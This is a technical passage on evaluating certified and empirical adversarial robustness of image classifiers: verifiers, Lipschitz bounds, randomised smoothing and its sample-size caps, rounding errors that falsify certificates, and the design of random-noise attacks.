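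For the same classifier and budget, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the classifier robust on all the others, so its robust accuracy is 95.62%. The lower and upper bounds are equal here, which is rare. Exact search can also find errors that attacks miss. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that their network still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts, but exhaustive search found a change within the budget that made the network classify it as a two.

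### What the choice of method changes

The same calculations work for any budget ε in the small example. The last column gives the budget at which each method's bound reaches zero, so each method proves robustness for any smaller budget.

| Method | Bound at ε = 0.1 | Bound for general ε | Proves robustness below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.15 | 0.25 − 4ε | 0.0625 |
| Linear relaxation | −0.05 | 0.25 − 3ε | 0.083 |
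| Exact search | +0.05 | 0.25 − 2ε | 0.125 |

The network is the same in every row, but the exact method proves robustness at twice the budget that interval bounds do. It is therefore worth trying a tighter method on undecided images, as in the cascade of Maleki and Adibi, since each image needs only one valid proof.

All of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. A bound of 0.05 is safe in the example, but a bound of 0.0000001 on a large network may be smaller than the accumulated rounding error. Ladner and colleagues describe how the 2026 competition handled rounding in counterexamples. An altered image had to satisfy the original limits exactly, and the organisers recomputed the network's outputs in a fixed software environment. If the outputs met the condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the program got its points, but the organisers did not treat the result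 as refuting another program's proof. Evaluators would likewise do well to treat a bound very close to zero as undecided unless the verifier accounts for rounding.

### Lipschitz bounds

The methods so far repeat their analysis for every image. A Lipschitz bound is a single number L for the whole network, which limits how fast its output can change. If the image moves by an ℓ2 distance d, the list of logits moves by at most L·d. The margin is the difference between two logits, and it changes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, so it can fall by at most √2·L·d. Brau and colleagues give the resulting certificate:

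certified ℓ2 radius = margin / (√2·L)

Once L is known, certifying an image takes no longer than classifying it. The certificate shows only that the label stays the same, so an evaluator still has to check that the label is correct.

Computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard, so *LiST* (2026) follows the usual practice of multiplying together a constant for each layer. For a linear layer, this constant is its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any input. For a ReLU, it is 1. The product is a valid L, but it is calculated as if the direction each layer stretches most were also the one the next layer stretches most. If each of 20 layers contributed an overestimate of 50%, the product would be more than 3,000 times too large, and the certified radius would be too small by the same factor.

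The small network is an exception because its bound happens to be exact. Its first layer stretches every direction by a factor of √2, and its final sum stretches by at most √2, so the product is 2. The network outputs the margin itself, so the extra factor of √2 drops out and the certified radius is 0.25/2 = 0.125. The margin reaches zero at exactly that distance, when x1 rises to 0.625. The bound is exact because the first layer is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths. In the ℓ∞ norm, the same two layers each have a constant of 2, and the product of 4 gives a radius of only 0.0625, half the true value.

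For this reason, most Lipschitz-bounded networks use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal layers and fix L at 1. According to Brau and colleagues, designers can add a training penalty that pushes each weight matrix towards orthogonality, compute each matrix from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives a suitable result, or use an optimiser that only moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. The penalty makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal, so an evaluator should compute the constants from the finished weights rather than assume they equal 1. Training also has to enlarge the margins, because a network with L = 1 and tiny margins gives certificates that are valid but too small to be useful.

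The strongest recent networks of this kind are in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). They replace convolutions with orthogonal matrices and shifts of the image's features, neither of which changes lengths, and have up to two billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, with extra computer-generated training images, a version with 512 million parameters has 92.7% clean accuracy and 68.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 72/255 (about 0.28). ImageNet is harder. The largest model has 41.0% clean accuracy and certifies 22.4% of images at a radius of 1, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network in the paper's comparison.

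Lipschitz bounds mainly suit defences designed around them. A standard attention layer, the central part of a transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any existing network, called the base classifier, without analysing its layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the base classifier on many such noisy copies of the image, and outputs the most common class. The certificate covers only this smoothed classifier, not the base classifier.

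Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the vote protects an image. If the winning label's share of the votes is at least p, and p is more than one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the voting classifier's label. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

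The proof considers the worst base classifier that is consistent with the votes. Suppose the true label is "cat" and the attacker moves the image by a distance r. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and "cat" loses votes if the cloud leaves the region where the base classifier answers "cat". Only the total share of "cat" votes is known, so the proof has to allow for the region whose shape makes the move most costly. This worst region turns out to be everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. To hold a share p of the original cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the move, "cat" keeps a share of

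Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which is more than one half exactly when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.989, for example, the boundary is 1.145 away. In the worst case, "cat" still has about 61% of the votes after a move of length 1 and loses its majority when the move reaches 1.145. No larger radius can be proved from the vote share alone, since the worst-case base classifier would fail just beyond it. Cohen and colleagues also connect the result with Lipschitz bounds by noting that applying Φ⁻¹ to a label's vote share gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier.

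The base classifier needs to recognise noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. More recent work often uses a diffusion model to remove most of the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier.

### Counting the votes

The exact vote share would require every possible noise pattern, so the evaluator estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues' procedure runs as follows:

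1. Fix σ, the number of samples n and the failure probability α in advance. They used n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.
2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common label.
3. Classify n fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that label. Fresh copies are necessary because the first 100 have already influenced the choice of label.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the label's true vote share, which lies above the true share with probability at most α.
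5. If p is more than one half, report the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, report no certificate.

Step 4 usually uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. For k votes out of n, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives this bound as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which statistics software can compute directly.

The lower bound for a unanimous vote is simple enough to compute on a pocket calculator. If the true share is p, the probability that all 100,000 copies receive the same label is p^100,000. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives p = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.81. The table shows how quickly the radius shrinks as the vote becomes less one-sided.

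| Votes for the winner, out of 100,000 | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 2.29σ |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 1.26σ |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.24σ |

Losing 1% of the votes reduces the radius by about 40%. Allowing for sampling error matters much less in the second row than in the first. With 99,000 votes, using the raw share of 0.99 would give 2.33σ, only slightly more than the correct 2.29σ. With a unanimous vote, the raw share is 1, so the formula would give an infinite radius, which 100,000 samples cannot justify.

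### The sample size caps the radius

No image can do better than a unanimous vote, so with these settings 3.81σ is the largest radius that the procedure can certify for any image and any classifier. Even a classifier that answers "cat" to everything, and so can never change its answer, gets a radius of 3.81σ. More samples raise the cap, but slowly:

| Samples per image | Largest certifiable radius (α = 0.001) |
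|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Cohen and colleagues give a round figure of about 100,000 samples to reach 4σ, but the formula yields about 218,000. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million.

The cap explains why certified accuracy in published results often declines gently with the radius and then drops to zero. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5 that certifies 34.8% of images at a radius of 1.5 and none at 2.0. They used 10,000 samples, so the cap was about 1.60. The zero therefore results from the sample size and σ, and does not show whether adversarial examples exist at a distance of 2.0. The cap is also useful for checking published figures. Cohen and colleagues' summary table for ImageNet lists σ = 0.5 as the best noise level at a radius of 2.0, with 19% certified.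 With 100,000 samples the cap for that σ is 1.91, so the listed noise level is presumably a misprint.

Raising σ raises the cap in proportion, but the added noise also hides more of the image. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet results, doubling σ from 0.5 to 1.0 raises certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 from zero to 24.0%, but lowers clean accuracy from 74.4% to 56.0%. They try to avoid this trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image. The certificate holds only where the choice of σ stays the same, so they also smooth the model that chooses σ and report the smaller of the two radii. The failure probabilities of the two steps add up, so they split the total allowance of 0.001 between the steps.

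On ImageNet, the best single σ certified more images than choosing σ per image at every reported radius, including 52.4% against 48.0% at a radius of 1. On CIFAR-10, choosing σ per image certified more than fixed noise levels did at radii of 1.75 and above. Choosing σ per image is therefore attractive for a classifier that must handle many radii at once, but an evaluator testing a defence at one stated budget will often do better with one well-chosen σ.

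Smoothing does much better than Lipschitz bounds at large ℓ2 radii on ImageNet, reaching 52.4% at a radius of 1, compared with 22.4% for Hu and colleagues' method. But it is a poor way to certify the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball that covers every change within that budget needs a radius of about 1.74. Certifying that radius with 100,000 samples requires a σ of at least 0.46 even when the votes are unanimous, and Sun and colleagues' method certifies only 8.8% of images at a radius of 1.75. Certified training followed by an ordinary verifier reaches about 35% for the ℓ∞ budget.

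### Cost and failure probability

Drawing 100,000 samples means running the base classifier 100,000 times. This took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. At that rate, the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers usually test on would take over 1,500 hours. *RRISE* (2026) gives this figure as its reason for seeking a faster method. Most researchers instead certify a random subset.

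Many of these samples are unnecessary. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that ten samples may be enough to show that certifying an image is hopeless. However, an evaluator who uses the ordinary confidence bound must fix the number of samples beforehand. Looking at the votes as they come in and then deciding whether to stop or draw more breaks the guarantee, because each extra look is another chance to overestimate the share. Voráček instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability 1 − α, so the evaluator can stop at any time.

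Hu and colleagues argue that any chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing this chance takes many more samples. The first point depends on the application's requirements, but the second seems overstated. At α = 0.001 per image, the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 images is at most ten, which would change certified accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Setting α to one in ten million per image is enough to make all 10,000 certificates hold with 99.9% probability. With the same 100,000 samples, this lowers the cap on the certified radius only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. Keeping it at 3.81σ would take about 2.3 times as many samples.

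The proof concerns the vote over all possible noise, but a deployed system can only test a small sample of it for each image. Cohen and colleagues let their system decline to answer when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, it declined 12% of the time with 100 samples and 1% of the time with 10,000. They acknowledge that an attacker can make it decline much more often, even within the certified radius, by altering an image so that the vote is nearly even. The evaluator should therefore report how many samples the deployed classifier uses and how often it declines, alongside the certified accuracy. If the threat model counts declining as a failure, the certificate needs an extra margin, for example by requiring the winning label to keep well over half of the votes after the attacker's change.

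## Comparing the proved bound with the attacks

An evaluator who has run both a verifier and attacks on a defence can compare the results image by image. For an image that the classifier labels correctly when unaltered, there are four possible outcomes:

| | No attack succeeded | An attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier certified the image | robust | contradiction |
| Verifier did not certify it | undecided | not robust |

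The undecided images, which are neither certified nor successfully attacked, make up the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The gap exists because the verifier is too loose, the attacks are too weak, or both. If an attack succeeds on a certified image, there is an error in the proof, in the code, or in how the verifier or the attack applied the threat model.

The two percentages can look consistent even when the results for individual images contradict each other. Suppose a verifier certifies 400 of 1,000 images and 450 survive the attacks. Ten of the 400 certified images could still be among the 550 that did not survive, and only the results for each image would show this.

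### What the attack missed and what the verifier missed

The gap is the sum of two parts:

(accuracy under attack − robust accuracy) + (robust accuracy − certified accuracy)

The left-hand bracket is the share of images on which the attacks missed an adversarial example. The right-hand bracket is the share of images that are robust but that the verifier failed to certify. Evaluators can usually measure only the sum of the two.

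Small networks are an exception, because exact search can determine for every image whether any attack within the budget would succeed. The verifiers that Tjeng and colleagues compared are long out of date, but their comparison remains one of the few direct measurements of how much PGD misses. For one MNIST network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, PGD found errors on 22.70% of the test images. The true error rate was 25.79%, and the best earlier verifier could prove only that it was at most 35.03%. The table gives the same figures for four networks of one design, each trained for its own budget.

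| ℓ∞ budget | Errors PGD found | True errors | Earlier proved limit | Missed by PGD (points) | Excess in the proved limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 1.14 | 6.82 |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 3.09 | 9.24 |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 9.76 | 13.51 |

At budgets up to 0.3, the verifier's looseness accounts for at least about three quarters of the gap between the proved bound and the attack results. At 0.4, missed adversarial examples account for a much larger share, and PGD missed a fifth of the images that had one.

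PGD nearly always succeeded when the closest adversarial example was much nearer than the budget allowed, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached the budget. Tjeng and colleagues explain that PGD succeeds only if it starts at a point from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example, and there are fewer such points when all the adversarial examples are far from the original image. They used a single random start for this analysis, so more restarts would probably have found some of the adversarial examples PGD missed. They also point out that someone could train a network to have many adversarial examples just inside the budget, and it would then appear robust when tested with PGD even though it wasn't.

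How much of the gap comes from the verifier depends heavily on the network and the software. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, the best incomplete verifier could certify, on average, less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. On another network, exact search timed out for 16% of the images, leaving the error rate between 14.36% and 30.81%. Tjeng and colleagues then set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero. Clean accuracy hardly changed, the proved upper limit on the error rate fell from 30.81% to 18.26%, and the share of images with known adversarial examples rose slightly, from 14.36% to 15.03%. Although the altered network computes a different function, the result suggests that most of the original gap came from the verifier.

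Changing only the solver can also turn an exact figure into a range. The exact figure of 4.38% in the table's first row came from the commercial solver Gurobi. With the same encoding and network, the free solver GLPK gave a range from 3.50% to 7.30%. The lower end is below the 4.11% that PGD found, so a slow verifier can find fewer adversarial examples than PGD. An evaluator should therefore combine the adversarial examples from both.

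### How far from the minimum an attack stops

The 2017 small-copy study by Carlini and colleagues measured distances instead of error rates. It therefore also shows how close a strong gradient attack came to the proved minimum on each of its 90 targets (nine wrong classes for each of ten images).

Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 ℓ∞ searches on the ordinary network and 81 of the 90 on the adversarially trained one. In those searches, the attack's changes were on average within about 12% of the proved minimum for both networks. But the true minimum was often 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, and for one image of a nine it was between 21% and 47% smaller, depending on the target class. In the most extreme cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example, and the attack settled in a worse local minimum. Taking random steps before following the gradient did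 not help much. Taking a small step towards the true minimum helped, but an attacker would not normally know where that minimum is.

An attack that overshoots the minimum by around 12% will miss images whose nearest adversarial example is only just inside the budget, which fits the pattern Tjeng and colleagues saw. An evaluator can check for such misses with little extra compute by raising the budget by 10% or 20%. If accuracy under attack drops steeply, many images have adversarial examples close to the original limit, and the attack may have missed some that lie inside it.

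The study proved the gain from adversarial training on the 35 targets for which Reluplex finished on both networks. The average minimum distance for these targets rose 4.2-fold, from 0.039 to 0.165. Measured by the attack alone, the gain would have been almost the same, from 0.042 to 0.18, because the attack overshot the minimum by similar proportions on both networks. For a defence that masks gradients, the attack would overstate the gain because it would overshoot much further on the defended network.

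Two details make the 4.2-fold figure less impressive. Adversarial training reduced the minimum distance for 7 of the 35 targets, by 12.8% on average. The 35 targets are also not a random sample, because on the ordinary network Reluplex mostly finished for targets with close adversarial examples. Across all 90 targets, the attack's average distance rose about 3.5-fold, from 0.063 to 0.219. The 3.5-fold figure is only an estimate, but it is probably a better guide to the typical gain on these ten images.

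### The gap in 2026

Current verifiers can nearly close the gap between the proved bound and the attack results on networks designed for them. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a student network to combine tight interval bounds with the behaviour of a teacher network, which had the same design but only adversarial training. They attacked both networks with AutoAttack and tried to certify both with α,β-CROWN.

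| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Student under AutoAttack | Student certified | Gap (points) | Teacher under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 | 98.97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 | 41.99% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 | 33.16% |

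For the student networks, AutoAttack can have missed no more than the gap, which is at most 0.85 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This is better evidence than any number of further attacks could provide.

Melis and colleagues list the teachers' certified accuracy as approximately zero because α,β-CROWN certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are a very small sample: even if they are typical, a network with up to about 26% certifiable images would fail on all ten at least 5% of the time. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is still clearly enormous, but it is very little evidence of whether the teachers are robust. Adversarial training has withstood years of attacks, so the verifier's limits probably explain most of the gap. However, the ensemble defence whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.8% to 11.3% also had a high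 initial score and no lower bound, and the weakness of the initial attack explained at least 50 points of its gap.

Comparing two defences requires both the certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the student's certified accuracy of 93.98% is higher than the teacher's accuracy under attack of 93.83%, so the student is more robust on this test set. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student's robust accuracy is between 65.08% and 68.39%, and the teacher's could be anything up to 72.41%, so the bounds don't show which is more robust. Comparing only certified accuracies there would favour the student by a wide margin, while comparing only accuracies under attack would favour the teacher.

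The procedure of Melis and colleagues cannot reveal a contradiction between the proved bound and the attacks. They discard misclassified images, run AutoAttack on the rest, and run the verifier only on images that AutoAttack fails to break. This saves a lot of computing time, but an image that AutoAttack breaks never reaches the verifier, so certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack even if the verifier is faulty.

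### How rounding makes a proof wrong

Most proofs ignore rounding, which can depend on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. Calculated from left to right in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, this comes to 0, because the format cannot store 2^53 + 1. Reordered as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, it comes to 1. Different processors and software libraries add up a network's values in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different logits on different machines.

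Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to refute certificates from MIPVerify, the exact verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. Their networks were adversarially trained classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack works as follows:

1. Darken a certified test image until the verifier still certifies it but would refuse if the brightness factor were less than 0.0000001 lower.
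2. Use the verifier to find an allowed change that brings the margin almost to zero.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to small patches of the result, staying within the budget, and keep those that lower the margin on the real network. Repeat until the label changes.

The last step works because changes this small affect the logits only through rounding, which shifts them almost at random. Jia and Rinard constructed such images for five ways of computing convolutions in the PyTorch software library, on ordinary processors and graphics cards. Each method rounds differently, so each needs its own adversarial images.

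Their certified starting images are darkened copies chosen to be borderline, so they do not show whether ordinary test images are at risk. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test images. This matters to an evaluator who reports the largest certifiable radius for each image, because choosing the largest radius makes every certificate borderline.

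At a fixed budget, most certificates hold with some margin. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that uses exact fractions and whose program has been formally proved correct. The certifier makes no rounding errors, but the networks do. Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested, which classify MNIST digits, clothing (Fashion MNIST) and CIFAR-10 photographs. With the usual 32-bit arithmetic, these occurred only at ℓ2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. With 16-bit arithmetic, which many deployed systems use to save memory, they occurred at radii of up to 0.009. At the standard budgets for these networks, which are between 0.141 and 0.3, a PGD search found no false certificate for any test image.

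Murray then altered the MNIST network's weights so that it adds one million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and the certifier's calculation stays the same. But 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so much of the detail in the hidden values disappears. The network still labelled 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 at the standard budget. The search found adversarial examples for 24 of the approved images. Similar changes led to 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, which was 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 network's certificates. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss adversarial examples.

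So rounding is a minor risk when evaluators test a defence with ordinary weights at a fixed budget, but a serious one when someone with a reason to cheat supplies the weights. Murray's own certifier adds a proved limit on the rounding error to the condition each image must meet. It rejected every certificate the searches had refuted, and on most of the networks it rejected few valid ones.

### How the competition settles disagreements

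Verifiers also contain software bugs. VNN-COMP can expose some of them because many programs attempt the same problems. A program that claims to have found a counterexample must prove it. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this effectively changed the problem. One program could correctly prove that no altered image within the budget causes an error, while another received credit for an altered image slightly outside it. The 2026 rules therefore allow no tolerance on the input. They also put counterexamples whose outputs meet the failure condition only to within 10⁻⁴ in a separate class, which cannot count against another program's proof. A borderline image could still change status on another machine.

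The published count of incorrect results covers the competition's main track and also includes missing counterexamples. Agate, an early prototype, had 955. These cannot all be false proofs, because on one benchmark it received 18 penalties although at most 13 of the problems had a counterexample. Seven other programs had 180 between them:

| Program | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
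|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The remaining five programs, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. α,β-CROWN had one failure and 3,164 correct answers, which is a good record. But every program's failure count is a minimum, because a false proof is detected only if another program finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise it earns points like any other proof.

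### When the two results only seem to conflict

Some attacks seem to contradict a proved bound only because the two results concern different claims. A randomised smoothing certificate covers the vote over noisy copies of the input, so an adversarial example for the base classifier does not refute it. Even an attack on the vote needs careful interpretation, because the evaluator has to estimate the vote from samples and the certificate has a small stated chance of being wrong.

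Pixel scaling is another likely cause. Code for CIFAR-10 usually divides the pixel values by their standard deviation, which is about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the evaluator gives the verifier a budget of 8/255 in these rescaled units, the verifier proves robustness only to changes of about 2/255 in the original pixels. An attack that uses 8/255 in the original pixels would then appear to refute many certificates that are correct for the smaller budget.

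Many certifiers, including the one Murray tested, prove only that the label stays the same under every allowed change. If the classifier labels a cat as a dog under all of those changes, the certificate is correct, but the image still counts as an error in both accuracies. Murray therefore reports the share of images that are both certified and correctly labelled. A "certification rate" reported alone may include misclassified images.

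### What a correct certificate leaves out

The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues points out that certificates cover only the images examined, while proofs in cryptography cover a whole algorithm. Using certified accuracy as an estimate for new photographs assumes that those photographs resemble the test images.

Certificates are also specific to a norm. A proof for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 does not cover an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5, who can concentrate the change on a few pixels. Shifting a photograph by one pixel may be hardly noticeable but can change the values along sharp edges by far more than 8/255. Attacks outside the stated norm do not break the original claim, but Carlini and colleagues regard them as useful research because they show where a defence has limited value in practice.

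The certificate also applies only to one set of weights in one numerical format. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* cites work showing that verifiers for ordinary floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantised ones, which store their numbers as small integers. If the developers compress the network after the evaluation, the evaluator needs to verify the compressed version.

### Checks to run

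1. Give the verifier and the attacks the same images, weights and preprocessing, and state the norm and budget in original pixel units. Save every altered image, along with both results for each test image.
2. Fill in the four-way table from the start of this section for the correctly classified images, and investigate every contradiction before reporting any accuracy.
3. Run the verifier on at least a few dozen images that the attacks have already broken. It should certify none of them.
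4. Run the verifier once with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. An attacker can then turn any image into the same flat grey, so certificates for images with two different labels would prove that the verifier or its setup is faulty.
5. For each contradiction, measure the altered image against the original in 64-bit arithmetic, and recompute its margin on the deployed system and at higher precision. A margin of −0.000001 that changes sign points to rounding, while a margin of −0.5 almost certainly means a bug or mismatched settings.
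6. Choose perhaps 50 undecided images at random and spend much more time on them. Try a tighter verifier with a longer time limit, and run attacks from many starting points, including the points where the verifier's bound was lowest. Report how many images each side resolved, since this gives a rough idea of where the gap comes from.
7. Repeat the attacks with a budget 10% to 20% larger, and report the result separately from the accuracy at the stated budget.
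8. Count the certificates whose margin bound is close enough to zero for rounding to matter. If someone else supplied the weights, use a verifier that accounts for rounding in the network as well as in its own calculations.

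## Running a random-noise attack

A random-noise attack adds many random changes to a correctly classified image, all within the budget, and succeeds if any of them makes the classifier give a wrong label. It needs no gradients, so gradient masking cannot mislead it. For each image, the evaluator does the following:

1. Run the classifier on the unaltered image. If the label is already wrong, set the image aside and count it as an error in the accuracy under attack.
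2. Draw a random change of the full size that the budget allows.
3. Add it to the original image and move any value outside the valid pixel range back to the nearest valid value. This is called clipping.
4. Run the classifier on the result. If the label is wrong, save the image and stop.
5. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with fresh noise, until the planned number of draws is used up.

### Drawing noise for each norm

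For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the evaluator can draw the change to each pixel value uniformly between −ε and ε, or choose +ε or −ε with equal probability. The random-sign method always produces a corner of the allowed box. On a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255, its perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, compared with about 1.00 for uniform noise.

It is sensible to try both uniform changes and corners. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, drew 200 of each per image, and adding the corners raised the success rate significantly. However, they had deliberately altered the classifiers to have an adversarial example at a corner, so the gain may be smaller on an ordinary defence.

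For an ℓ2 budget, the evaluator draws a vector of 3,072 numbers from a standard normal distribution, divides it by its Euclidean length and multiplies it by ε, which makes every direction equally likely. The evaluator doesn't need to vary the length, because in 3,072 dimensions practically all of an ℓ2 ball's volume lies within 1% of the radius from its surface.

An ℓ0 budget limits how many pixels may change, but not by how much. To run a random-noise attack within this budget, the evaluator picks that number of pixels at random and gives each a random colour. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks*, used this as a baseline for an attack that searches for the best single pixel. Random changes caused errors on 49.70%, 41.72% and 15.57% of images for three CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 68.71%, 72.85% and 63.53% for the optimised search. They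 report that the random search made 100 attempts per image, but also that both methods used 80,000 evaluations, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

When an attack can change only one pixel, an evaluator can use 10,000 runs better by searching systematically than by drawing at random. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and eight colours have red, green and blue values that are each 0 or 255, so trying every combination takes 8,192 runs. This search may miss errors that occur only at intermediate colours.

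### What clipping does to the change

Clipping makes the change smaller, because noise that would raise a pixel value already at its maximum has no effect. In an image of only black and white pixels, clipping removes about half of the changes, which shortens the ℓ2 length by about 29%.

Simply multiplying the noise by a larger number causes more clipping, so the right factor is not obvious. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, show how to compute it exactly. Suppose δᵢ is the noise for pixel value i and sᵢ is the distance that this value can move in the noise's direction before it reaches the limit. After scaling by η and clipping, the squared ℓ2 length is

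Σ min(η²δᵢ², sᵢ²).

This sum is piecewise linear in η² and never decreases as η² grows. Its slope changes whenever another value reaches its limit. The algorithm sorts the values of η² at which the slope changes, finds the segment in which the sum reaches ε², and solves for η there.

For example, an image might have two values, 0.5 and 0.9. Noise of (0.3, 0.4) has a length of 0.5, but the second value can rise only by 0.1 before reaching the maximum of 1, so the clipped change has a length of 0.32. Scaling the noise by 1.63 before clipping raises the first value by 0.49 and the second by 0.1, which restores the length to 0.5.

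ℓ∞ noise needs no such correction, and scaling it up would push other pixel values over the limit. Clipping random signs still gives a corner of the region that satisfies both the budget and the pixel range.

### Matching the noise to the budget

The checklist specifies "random noise of the correct norm", so the evaluator should choose σ to fit the budget. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about σ√3,072, or 55.4σ. With σ = 0.1, the length is about 5.5 before clipping. If the ℓ2 budget is 0.5, this noise is 11 times too long, and the errors it causes are not evidence against the defence's claim. The correct σ is about 0.009. About half of the draws would still slightly exceed the budget, so the evaluator should rescale each one to exactly 0.5.

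The same σ also gives a longer noise vector on larger images. On a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph, σ = 0.1 gives a length of about 39.

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) tests whether the shape of the noise used in training matters apart from its size. To match the sizes of two kinds of noise, it pairs uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel value with ℓ2 noise of up to 3.2, the typical length of the uniform noise on a CIFAR-10 image.

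Other mistakes make the attack too weak. If an evaluator scales noise to an ℓ2 length of 8/255 when the budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞, the typical change to a pixel value is about a seventh of one brightness step, and rounding to whole steps would remove nearly all of it. Scaling Gaussian noise until its largest entry equals 8/255 also weakens the attack, because most of the other entries are then far below the limit. The noise then has an ℓ2 length of only around 0.5, compared with 1.74 for random signs.

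### How many draws

Carlini and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 random samples for each image in their checklist, but in the accompanying text they suggest a few hundred thousand, presumably also for each image, on about a hundred images. Athalye and colleagues had suggested 100,000 or more in 2018.

The number of draws determines how rare an error the attack can find. Let p be the share of random changes that cause a wrong label for a given image. The chance of at least one error in n independent draws is

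1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of changes that cause an error (p) | 100 draws | 10,000 draws | 300,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 26% |

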